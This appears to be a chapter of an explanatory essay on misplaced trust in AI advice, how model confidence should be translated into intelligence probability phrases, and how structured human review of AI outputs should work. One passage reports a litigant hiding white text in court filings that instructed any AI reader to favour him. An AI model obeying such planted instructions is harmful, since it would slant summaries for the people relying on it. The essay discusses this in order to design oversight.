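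The choice of remedy depends on whether doctors would have found the same error just as persuasive coming from a colleague, although the harm to the patient is the same either way. If doctors are misled because they rarely check any advice that sounds competent, a course about language models addresses only a small part of the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, have since turned to nudges rather than more teaching.

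### Short courses can make people reject good advice

A course that makes people more suspicious of everything reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, much as the official would by rejecting 100 judgements at random. To be useful, a course has to make people more suspicious of the judgements that are most likely to be wrong.

The training tested by Puppart and Aru (2025) in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* may have produced indiscriminate scepticism. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text, taking about four minutes, that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles and were shown ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong.

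Students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19%, and that difference was statistically significant. Overall, they made the appropriate choice on an average of about 4.6 of the eight puzzles, while the less informed students did so on 5.0.

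The study's design may have inflated the number of correct answers that students rejected. Students had to decide whether to use ChatGPT's answer before they could solve the puzzle themselves, and if they declined, that answer was removed from the options. A student who wanted to solve the puzzle first and then compare would have counted as rejecting a correct answer, although a course should encourage such checking. The sample was also very small. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance, and in one of them under-reliance also fell.

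Still, simply telling people to be sceptical has failed elsewhere. The research centre TRR 318 reports that Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau ran two experiments in which people classified images with AI advice that got worse over time. Urging participants to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to lower it.

Practising one particular check has had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in which 76 pupils at a French middle school tried out prompts, judged the replies and revised the prompts when necessary. Two days later these pupils and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information that the model needed.

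The trained pupils accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct. Their final scores were only slightly higher (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3).

Untrained pupils who replaced a good prompt with their own did about four points worse than when they kept it, whereas trained pupils showed no such drop. So the workshop seems to have taught pupils how to act on a doubt, which is more useful than the doubt alone. It may not have made them much better at noticing problems, because the improvement in telling complete prompts from incomplete ones could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes according to the timetable and didn't measure science ability beforehand,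 so the trained pupils may have been stronger to begin with.

### Showing people where a model fails

A developer could show users the limits of the specific system they are using, instead of giving them a general course. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 adults in the UK, who judged an AI system's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction. Before they started, some participants learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

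Showing people the system's limitations had a small and inconsistent effect. The researchers compared participants' trust in the individual predictions with six measures of the system's performance. On three of the six, the match between trust and performance differed significantly between people who had seen the limitations and people who had received the least information. Ratings of trust in the system as a whole did not reliably differ.

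The set of cases each participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust matched performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encounter matter more than what they learn in advance, which may be right, but the 31% is weak evidence for it. Participants rated their trust in the predictions at about 70 out of 100. If the system was right in 70% of one set of cases and 50% of another, a person who always answered 70 would look well calibrated on the first set and badly calibrated on the second without having noticed any difference. The cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

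Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, unsurprisingly, because participants never found out which predictions were right. A warning that blurred photographs can mislead the system helps people who can see the blur, but it doesn't help them notice when the system gets a sharp photograph wrong.

### Literacy scores and actual decisions

A questionnaire may not show an employer whether a course on AI has worked. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had learned about models by playing the part of one scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), but rated their own ability to recognise persuasion by AI about the same as the control group did. Among the French pupils, answers to a questionnaire about AI did not correlate with scores on the science problems. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in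 Reverse* reports that people with more AI literacy overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

A better test would give staff a mix of correct and incorrect assessments from their own work and count both the incorrect ones they accepted and the correct ones they rejected.

### One cause among several

Lack of AI training is one cause of misplaced trust, but probably not the main one. Twenty hours of instruction protected the doctors less than it should have if lack of training were the main cause, and AI background did not help to explain why the cadets resisted bad advice. The clearest benefit of training so far comes from the French workshop, where pupils practised something they could do without being scientists.

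Subject knowledge isn't a complete remedy either, as the doctors show, and it can lead people to dismiss good advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay participants made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions presented in several formats. When the AI was right, the tutors made more mistakes than the lay participants in three of the formats. The two groups did about equally well on the same questions without suggestions, so the tutors' extra mistakes apparently came from being less willing to accept help.

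None of these trials taught statistics on its own, so they don't show how much it would help. Researchers could compare the options directly by randomly assigning officials to a course on language models, a course on statistics or a session with a specialist in the subject, and then giving them all the same assessments to judge.

Until someone runs that trial, an office can best decide what to provide by considering which kind of error it most needs to prevent. A short course on how models fail is cheap and may be enough for invented matches and false references, if staff have time to look things up. To assess the forecast about the central bank, an official needs information about that particular judgement, from the system that produced it or from someone who can check it.

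## How a machine's uncertainty reaches the reader

The system may attach a probability to its forecast about the central bank, such as an 85% chance of devaluation within a year. An analyst weighs that figure against his other evidence and chooses a standard phrase such as "likely", which is usually what the official sees instead of the figure. She then forms her own belief from the phrase. The meaning can shift at each step.

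### From the model's score to the analyst's estimate

The 85% may be a score from a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. It may also be one of the internal probabilities that a language model computes. Or the model may have written "I am 85% confident" because someone asked. It writes that sentence as it writes any other, and the number is not guaranteed to match its internal probabilities or how often it has been right.

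Whatever the source of the figure, the analyst can't take it at face value until somebody has compared such figures with outcomes. A high AUC is no substitute for that comparison, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks its answers. Adding ten points to every figure would change the model's calibration but not its AUC.

To check calibration, the analyst needs a record of what happened when the tool reported each level of confidence. Here is an invented one for 500 earlier forecasts, with the phrases that British intelligence analysts would use:

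| Tool's stated confidence | Forecasts | Came true | Phrase for the stated figure | Phrase for the actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 86 (86%) | Almost certain | Highly likely |
| 85% | 200 | 140 (70%) | Highly likely | Likely |
| 60% | 200 | 116 (58%) | Likely | Likely |

An analyst who has this record should read the tool's 85% as about 70%, then adjust it for any relevant information the tool lacked. The correction works only while new forecasts resemble the old ones. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time, as conditions diverged from their training data.

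Dreslin and Baweja (2025) reviewed the research for the US Department of Energy in *Yes, No, Maybe So* and concluded that it remains unclear how analysts interpret the uncertainty that large models express. Their review does suggest that people benefit most when a system also explains why it is uncertain. An analyst given only a figure of 70% doesn't know what to look for, but he does if the tool also reports that it found few comparable countries.

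### The British and American scales

Britain and the United States both tightened their analysts' language after the intelligence failures over Iraqi weapons. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), an office that grew out of Lord Butler's 2004 review of those failures, maintains a scale called the Probability Yardstick. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives its current bands. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

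| UK phrase | UK band | US phrases | US band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
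| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British and American scales sometimes use different terms for the same odds. A 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one. The British scale also has gaps between its bands, so an analyst whose estimate is 78% has to round it, and one who thinks the odds are exactly even has no phrase that fits.

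PHIA prefers phrases because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. Fixed bands also discourage analysts from writing that something "might" happen, which sounds like a judgement but commits them to nothing. Britain's Defence Intelligence also uses the phrases in its public updates on the war in Ukraine.

But a phrase can be too vague for the decision a reader has to make. Suppose the official can pay $1 million to move her ministry's deposits out of the country, and that doing so would save $1.5 million if the currency fell. Moving them is worth the cost only if the chance of devaluation is above two thirds. "Likely" covers everything from 55% to 75%, so she can't tell from it whether to move the money. With the analyst's estimate of 70%, rough as it is, she could have decided.

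### Likelihood and analytical confidence

A likelihood phrase describes how probable an event is, and analytical confidence describes how strong the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. An analyst might put the chance of devaluation at 70% after going through the central bank's accounts, or after reading one old newspaper article. The analyst would call devaluation "likely" in both cases, but new information could easily overturn the second forecast.

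British analysts therefore add a rating of high, moderate or low confidence. They base it on the quality of their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. In a short statement, they explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how more work could reduce it.

A directive bars American intelligence analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to a paper from the US National Intelligence University, the 2007 version of the directive required analysts to give confidence levels but didn't define them, and senior readers complained that the results were confusing. In 2013 a deputy director of national intelligence issued guidance that separated the two ideas, and the 2015 version of the directive made the separation a general rule. The confusion continued, according to the paper,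 which draws on information up to April 2019.

Likelihood and confidence depend on many of the same things. Poor sources, for example, should both lower an analyst's confidence and move the estimate away from 0% and 100%. NIU says it is nonsensical for analysts to call an invasion almost certain while expressing low confidence in that judgement. It also observes that analysts appear to rate their confidence "moderate" in most products, which gives readers very little information.

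Machine output makes it easier to confuse likelihood with confidence. If a language model's output includes the phrase "highly confident" about a devaluation, an analyst may be tempted to record high confidence. But the phrase is at best an estimate of how likely the devaluation is. The analyst's confidence rating should depend on where the model's data came from and whether anyone has tested the model on similar forecasts.

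Readers also want to use confidence ratings to decide whether to wait for more information. Isaksen and McNaught, in *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, interviewed ten senior military readers in Norway and eight intelligence analysts. The readers found it hard to see how analysts had arrived at their confidence ratings. Both groups agreed that it was important to know whether further collection and analysis might lead to a different decision. The official may do well to wait if the central bank publishes its accounts in two weeks, but not if nothing new is due for a year. A rating of "moderate confidence" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

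### How people understand words and numbers

Most of the Norwegian readers preferred likelihoods in words, but people disagree about what the words mean. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart that linked 12 people to an insurgent group. Each link was labelled with a phrase expressing likelihood, and participants circled the percentage chance that the person belonged to the group.

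| Phrase | Midpoint of the UK band | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 2.5% | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | 15% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 30% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 45% | 60% |
| Likely | 65% | 70% |
| Highly likely | 85% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 97.5% | 95% |

Most of the medians are close to the intended values, with two serious exceptions. Participants typically judged a "remote chance" to be three times as probable as something "highly unlikely". They also read "realistic possibility" as more likely than not, although an analyst who follows the Yardstick uses it to mean less likely than not.

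Individual answers varied widely around the medians. Readings of "remote chance" ran from 5% to 65%, and the highest and lowest answers for a phrase were 64 percentage points apart on average. Each person was more consistent, giving the same figure 84% of the time when a phrase appeared twice on the chart.

A British minister might not misread "remote chance" as badly as the participants, who were not native English speakers and had no key to the phrases. But a key may help less than hoped. Dhami and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attaching numerical ranges to the phrases did little to reduce disagreement, because people found it hard to give up the meanings they already had. Dhami and colleagues also tried replacing the words with lines of different darkness or thickness, but neither did better than words.

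Critics of probability phrases would rather print the number. Two people who read "70%" at least start from the same figure, and an analyst can combine several probabilities by arithmetic but tends to guess when combining phrases. But readers need some numeracy to use numbers, which can also suggest precision that isn't there. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in 1976, with letters to show confidence in the sources, but ended the experiment.

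An analyst worried about false precision could write "likely (65–75%)", which would give the official most of what she needs to decide about the deposits. But stating a number doesn't correct a bad estimate. If the analyst had copied the tool's 85% without checking the tool's track record, the official would have been misled even though she understood him correctly.

### What senior officials wanted from AI

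Hughes and her colleagues studied how this chain might work in British government. They did the study at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Between June 2023 and January 2024, they held interviews and focus groups with 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials dealt with an invented threat to an election, using reports based on the output of a fictitious classifier.

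The senior officials trusted AI more to identify events than to find their causes. They would use its output to start an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action on it alone. This makes sense as a general rule, because other sources can often confirm that something happened, while a claim about its cause requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. However, a reader who applied the rule too freely could still have believed Copilot's mistake in Birmingham, since it was about an event, a football match.

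The officials' demand for corroboration would have caught that mistake. They wanted support from sources that people could interpret, and a list of fixtures would have been enough. But Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI output by hand could use up the time the tool had saved. Corroboration also has to come from an independent source, so a second police document that repeated the Copilot search would have added no evidence.

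Overall, the officials scrutinised the AI-based intelligence much more closely than they usually would other sources. The exercise can't show whether they were too sceptical. Nobody could count the good outputs they rejected, because the classifier didn't exist, and no comparison group received the same claims from a human source. The officials also knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful.

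### One rating for a whole system

Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts simplify the technical information in stages before it reaches the reader. An analyst would start with details such as the origin of the training data and the system's error rates, precision (the share of its alerts that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds). The analyst would reduce these to two measures, accuracy and historic consistency, and then combine the two into a single "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would help the analyst choose the likelihood phrase and write the confidence statement.

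An invented example shows what can disappear along the way. Two classifiers each examine 1,000 social media accounts, 100 of which belong to a foreign influence campaign:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged | 60 | 140 |
| Campaign accounts among them | 50 | 90 |
| Campaign accounts missed | 50 | 10 |
| Total errors | 60 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Precision | 83% | 64% |
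| Recall | 50% | 90% |

Classifiers A and B get the same final rating if accuracy means the share of all accounts sorted correctly and both have been equally consistent in the past. But an account that A flags is "highly likely" to belong to the campaign, while one that B flags is only "likely" to. If a minister asks whether the government has found the whole campaign, the answer also depends on the classifier, since A has found half of it and B nine tenths. Accuracy is a poor guide to this because only a tenth of the accounts belong to the campaign, so a program that flagged nothing would still be 90% accurate.

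The analyst can prevent most of this loss by choosing the measure that fits the reader's question before he simplifies anything. He needs precision for a decision about one account and recall for a question about the size of the campaign. Even then, a single rating for the system can't help the official tell one case from another, any more than labelling all 1,000 of her judgements "90% likely" would.

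Using one rating for both likelihood and confidence also risks counting the same weakness twice. Suppose the analyst lowers the forecasting tool's 85% to 70% because he knows the tool is overconfident. If he then gives the forecast a low confidence rating for the same reason, the official may lower the figure again, perhaps to 60%, and leave the deposits where they are. The analyst can avoid this by stating which weaknesses he has already allowed for.

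### Layered reports and expert briefings

Some simplification is unavoidable, because ministers have little time and many have little statistical training. The UK's Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson struggled with statistics and key terms when he was prime minister. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend layered reports, with the main assessment in plain language and technical annexes on the system's performance and limits available on request.

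The exercise with senior officials showed why one level of detail wouldn't suit everyone. Some participants demanded much more technical information, and those with expertise led the conversation, leaving others out of parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

An annex mainly helps people who know what to ask for. An official who has never heard of recall is unlikely to request it, so the analyst has to put anything that could change her decision in the main text. For the devaluation forecast, he might write:

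> Devaluation within a year is likely (about 70%). Our forecasting tool gave 85%, but we lowered this because only 70% of its earlier forecasts at that level came true. We have moderate confidence in our judgement because we do not know how much of the reserves the bank has pledged. The bank's accounts, due in two weeks, could change our view.

Hughes and colleagues also recommend short, optional briefings by experts just before high-stakes meetings. An expert can answer questions that the writer of an annex didn't foresee, and the officials in the exercise considered having one in the room essential. The researchers expect the need for briefings to fade as officials become more comfortable with AI. But officials can become more comfortable without getting better at spotting errors, so comfort would be the wrong test for dropping the briefings.

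Such detail takes analysts time to prepare, and some of the analysts in Norway were wary of adding more work. Their readers wanted more explanation when the risks were high and time allowed, so a ministry could reserve full annexes and briefings for decisions that meet both conditions.

### Telling readers that an AI was used

The safety advisory group in Birmingham received a police document with no sign that Copilot had contributed to it. Participants in the CETaS study generally thought a final report would seldom need more than a note that analysts had used AI, since the analysts remain responsible for allowing for its errors. They didn't want analysts to declare every minor use, because details about a tool that only helped to confirm a source could distract readers or lead them to give the tool too much weight.

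Hughes and colleagues call for formal guidance on when analysts should disclose their use of AI. One possible rule would require disclosure whenever an error by the AI would invalidate the conclusion. The police might have argued that this rule didn't cover the West Ham match, because the advisory group had already recommended a ban without hearing about the match. A stricter rule would have worked better there, by requiring the police to mark any AI-generated factual claim that nobody had checked elsewhere.

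A general label is unlikely to improve the match between trust and accuracy. If all 1,000 of the official's judgements are labelled "produced with AI", she may become more suspicious, but equally of the 900 right ones and the 100 wrong ones. The label may also not make her more suspicious, since participants in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiments sometimes followed an AI more readily than a human analyst.

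Information about particular outputs seems more promising. Dreslin and Baweja describe an experiment in which an AI assistant highlighted cases that experts were likely to disagree about and gave arguments for the competing answers. Experts who used it reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases than those with a conventional assistant. In another study they cite, people whose AI system showed its uncertainty lost less trust in it when it failed and better understood its limits.

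### Telling readers about a correction

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examines how people react when they learn that a check caught an error. In the study, 157 people played a student planning a semester's courses with a human adviser. In some sessions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser missed the mistake at first. The adviser then found it by consulting a rule book or running an AI check, or an AI monitor flagged it automatically. In the other sessions, the student chose only valid courses. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, and the AI never made a mistake.

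Participants who saw an error trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the same adviser again. Catching the error did not significantly raise trust in the AI, and the AI's involvement did not significantly change trust in the adviser. Trust generally fell most when the adviser worked alone and least when the AI monitored automatically, but these differences could be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out modest effects, and its participants had much less at stake than a patient or a minister.

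It was reasonable for participants to trust the adviser less after seeing a mistake. The sessions without errors had no invalid course for the adviser to miss, so participants had no such evidence against the adviser. But the reader of a corrected report needs to judge the report as it now stands, and the correction may have made it more reliable.

Suppose a reviewer checks the 200 judgements that the official's better tool marks as 70% likely to be right, and corrects all 60 errors among them. The number of correct judgements rises from 900 to 960 out of 1,000. If the official hears only that the reviewer found 60 errors, she may trust the judgements less than before, even though she should trust them more.

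A correction should sometimes worry the reader. If the reviewer happened to find one false reference and checked nothing else, the other references look more doubtful than before. A useful note therefore explains what the reviewer checked as well as what he changed. Unlike "corrected version", a note such as "We checked all 12 references and removed one" gives the reader a reason to trust the remaining 11.

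Analysts may be reluctant to add such notes if readers respond as these participants did, because admitting a correction risks losing the reader's trust. They can avoid that risk by fixing the error silently. If most analysts do this, the official can't tell a thoroughly checked report from one that nobody has checked.

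## How structured human review is supposed to work

The official could tell those two reports apart, without judging the central bank forecast herself, if she knew who had checked each one, against what evidence, and whether that person could have sent it back. An airline passenger who knows nothing about turbine blades relies on an engineer who inspected them by a known procedure and could have grounded the aircraft. Structured review is meant to give readers of machine-generated assessments the same kind of assurance.

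British intelligence already works this way with human sources. Hughes and colleagues describe busy senior readers who take analysts' confidence ratings at face value because other people have already validated the sources and challenged the reasoning. One interviewee thought a report had "gone wrong" if its reader needed any skill to interpret it.

A reviewer's approval is evidence only if the reviewer approves right assessments more readily than wrong ones. The ratio that Goldman uses for second opinions works here too:

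P(approval | right) / P(approval | wrong)

Suppose three reviewers each check the official's 1,000 judgements, of which 900 are right:

| | Approves everything | Rejects half at random | Checks against sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, approved | 900 | 450 | 855 |
| Wrong, approved | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Ratio | 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Chance that an approved judgement is right | 90% | 90% | 96.6% |

The second reviewer's approval gives the official no information about whether a judgement is right, even though he looks strict because he rejects 500 a year. The third reviewer detects 70% of the wrong judgements and rejects only 5% of the right ones, so hers is the only approval that gives the official more reason to trust a judgement.

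### Validating the system

An organisation should validate a system before anyone reviews its outputs, because reviewing the outputs of an unsuitable tool wastes the reviewers' time. Two official documents describe in detail how to do this. The UK Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) is guidance for everyone who commissions, produces or checks analysis in government, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is for American banks.

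The first step is to state what the tool will be used for. The official's ministry might write that its tool forecasts whether a country will devalue its currency within a year, to help officials decide where to keep deposits. This step is difficult for a general chatbot because people can ask it about anything. West Midlands Police would have learned little about Copilot's knowledge of football fixtures from tests of how well it summarises crime reports.

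The ministry then tests the tool on cases that resemble the real ones but weren't used to develop it. Developers usually set aside part of their data for this. That isn't enough for a language model, because its training data may include old news reports about which currencies fell, and it could repeat those outcomes instead of predicting them. The ministry therefore needs cases from after the model's training data ends.

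Next comes the pass mark, which the ministry should set before it sees any results. Take the 200 earlier cases, which included 12 devaluations. The table compares an invented tool with two crude alternatives:

| | Never forecast a devaluation | Flag every country with low reserves | The tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries flagged | 0 | 60 | 14 |
| Devaluations caught | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 51 | 4 |
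| Accuracy | 94% | 73% | 97% |

A program that never flags anything would pass a test that requires only 90% accuracy. The ministry would do better to require that the tool catch at least nine of the 12 devaluations and that at least two thirds of its alarms be right, because moving the deposits pays only when the chance of devaluation is above two thirds. The tool meets both requirements. It caught 10 of the 12 devaluations, and 10 of its 14 alarms were right, although 12 devaluations are too few to prove much.

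Next, someone with the authority to refuse the tool approves it for the stated use. The American guidance accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before validation is complete. In that case, the bank should explain the model's limitations to those affected and consider restricting its use.

After approval, the ministry has to monitor the tool. It can take up to a year to learn whether a forecast came true, but in the meantime the ministry can watch other signs, such as the share of countries the tool flags. The tool flagged 7% of the test cases, so if it flags 25% of countries one spring, the ministry should find out whether the world economy or the tool has changed.

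Finally, the ministry retests the tool after any important change, such as a new model from the vendor, new data or a rewritten prompt. *The AQuA Book* also suggests giving an analysis or model a "sunset date", after which nobody should use it. That seems especially sensible for a tool whose vendor can alter it without the ministry noticing.

### Reviewing an output

In output review, the reviewer first chooses whether to check everything, a random sample or the most doubtful items. For instance, the tax authority HMRC has a small team that reviews a sample of the department's most important models. The official's ministry might begin with the 200 judgements that the better tool marks at 70%.

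The reviewer then judges each item against sources outside the document. Karl Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner with a background in investigations, describes an example in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*. In Arbuckle v Tanner, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and apparent signature of a real transcriber. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber, who had neither made nor certified the documents. Reading the false transcripts more closely would probably not have exposed them.

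Where the stakes justify two reviewers, the organisation compares their verdicts. Suppose each rejects 60 of the 200 doubtful judgements, and 50 of these are the same. They also approve the same 130, so they agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%. But two people who each rejected 30% at random would agree 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

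If two reviewers agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 58% by chance, their kappa is (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.76, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A low kappa suggests that the reviewers need clearer criteria. Reviewers with a high kappa can still be wrong, because two economists can share a mistaken theory just as two models can share an error.

A third person settles the 20 disagreements, preferably by rechecking the sources rather than by compromising. The reviewers record what they checked, what they changed and which version they approved. Recording the version helps prevent the wrong one from being used. In another of Hopkins's cases, JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found and removed the fabricated authorities in an AI-generated draft, but the uncorrected draft had reached the court.

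The last step is to use the results to improve how the tool is used and reviewed. If most of the errors concern countries with several exchange rates, the ministry can stop using the tool for those countries or have every such forecast checked. Errors that reviewers missed deserve the same attention. When Britain's Department for Education got schools' funding allocations for 2024–25 wrong, it investigated why its quality assurance had missed the mistake and published an independent review.

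### What a review needs in order to count

A reviewer can go through all these steps and still add nothing if the organisation hasn't ensured that they are competent and have access to the evidence, enough time, independence and the authority to reject the assessment.

The competence a reviewer needs depends on the claim. A careful clerk can check references, so an organisation that sends everything to its most senior economist will use up his time on work the clerk could do. But if it sends everything to the clerk, the references will be correct while the arguments go unexamined.

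The reviewer also needs to see the evidence, including whatever the machine saw. In Elliott v New York Bariatric Group, a litigant hid tiny white text on the white background of his court filings, most of it instructing any AI system that read them to take his side. The trick failed because the court wasn't using AI for its decision. If it had been, a human reviewer comparing the AI's summary with the visible page would not have known why the summary was slanted.

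It is easier to promise reviewers time than to provide it. Hopkins imagines a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but whose output takes an experienced colleague fifteen minutes to check. At that rate, checking the official's 200 doubtful judgements would take 50 hours. This may be worth it, but a manager who has already counted the drafting time as saved is unlikely to have set aside those hours.

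A reviewer is independent if they didn't produce the assessment and have no stake in its passing. If a machine produced the assessment, the checking method must also be independent, so asking a second chatbot isn't enough.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to stop the assessment. Formal permission isn't enough if rejecting an assessment means that the minister goes into a meeting without a briefing and the reviewer is blamed. The American bank guidance addresses this by calling for reviewers with enough "organizational standing and influence" to bring about changes.

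### What four sets of rules require

*The AQuA Book* has the strictest requirements of the four on independence. It divides the work among a commissioner who requests the analysis, an analyst who does it, an assurer who checks it, and an approver who confirms that the checking was adequate. One person may fill several roles on a small job, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. The book classes most AI models as "black boxes", whose workings nobody can easily see, and places more weight on having subject experts check their outputs.

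The Federal Reserve issued its guidance in April 2026 with the two other federal bank regulators, replacing guidance from 2011. Under it, models should get "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. The guidance applies to statistical models and conventional AI, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly. A bank's credit-scoring model is covered, but a memo about a borrower written by a language model is not. Banks still have to choose their own controls for such tools. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about these tools.

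Of the four, only the EU's AI Act is law, and its oversight rules don't apply yet. They concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The ministry's currency forecasts would probably fall outside that category. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them a few days before. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

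The Act divides the duty between the provider of a system and the organisation that uses it. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do a great deal of harm.

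The fourth is a proposal from Hughes and colleagues, who noted in 2024 that the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems and no process for accrediting them. They recommended a central programme to accredit systems used in intelligence for robustness, security and transparency, with a record of each system's biases and what had been done about them. Each intelligence body would then decide whether an accredited system suited a particular problem, and the programme would accredit the body's process for deciding. This division makes sense because a central team can test whether a classifier is secure but can't foresee every question analysts will ask of it.

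| | *The AQuA Book* | US bank guidance | EU AI Act | CETaS proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Guidance, with some mandatory parts | Not enforceable in itself | Law, from December 2027 | Recommendation |
| Covers | All government analysis | Statistical models and conventional AI | High-risk AI systems | AI used in intelligence |
| Competence | Skilled, competent reviewers | Appropriate expertise | Competence and training | Technical experts for accreditation |
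| Time | Leaders should provide it | Procedures should allocate resources | "Necessary support" | Dedicated resources |
| Independence | Assurer is never the analyst | Enough to stay objective | Two separate checks for biometric matches only | Central accreditation of each body's process |
| Power to reject | Approver can withhold sign-off | Standing to bring about change | Overseer can override the system | Each body approves or refuses a use |

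The Act is the only one of the four to name automation bias. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the machine. But awareness may not help much, since flawed recommendations misled the doctors in Pakistan even though they had taken a course on AI.

None of the four explicitly requires an organisation to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. An office could therefore appoint a trained, independent assurer with full powers to reject, satisfy the rules, and never find out whether he catches 70% of the errors or 10%.

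### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026, after the draft had passed internal checks and the cabinet had approved it. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) pointed out that the draft had advocated "vigilant human oversight".

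The news site News24 exposed the problem. TechnoMag's *SA Minister Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It* reproduces part of a letter that identified six non-existent sources. They were cited with authors, volume numbers and page ranges, so the formatting gave readers no reason for suspicion. One was an article on regulating AI in South Africa from a supposed "AI Policy Journal".

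Malatsi said in a statement that the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations "without proper verification" (allAfrica, *South Africa*). He promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance, so there was evidently some quality assurance. He later told a parliamentary committee that internal checks had flagged nothing and that nobody had disclosed using AI to compile the references (Zawya, *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*).

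The missing step was apparently the second one in output review, judging the items against outside sources. The numbering in the letter shows that the list had at least 56 entries. At two minutes each, one person with no knowledge of AI policy could have looked up 60 references in two hours. Cabinet approval couldn't make up for the missing step, because ministers were presumably as ready to approve a draft with six invented references as one without them. The ratio for their approval was therefore about 1.

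It's safer for a department to check all references than to check them only when staff admit to using AI. Disclosure might have prompted somebody to check, but it depends on the honesty of the person most likely to be embarrassed. People also miscopy and misremember references.

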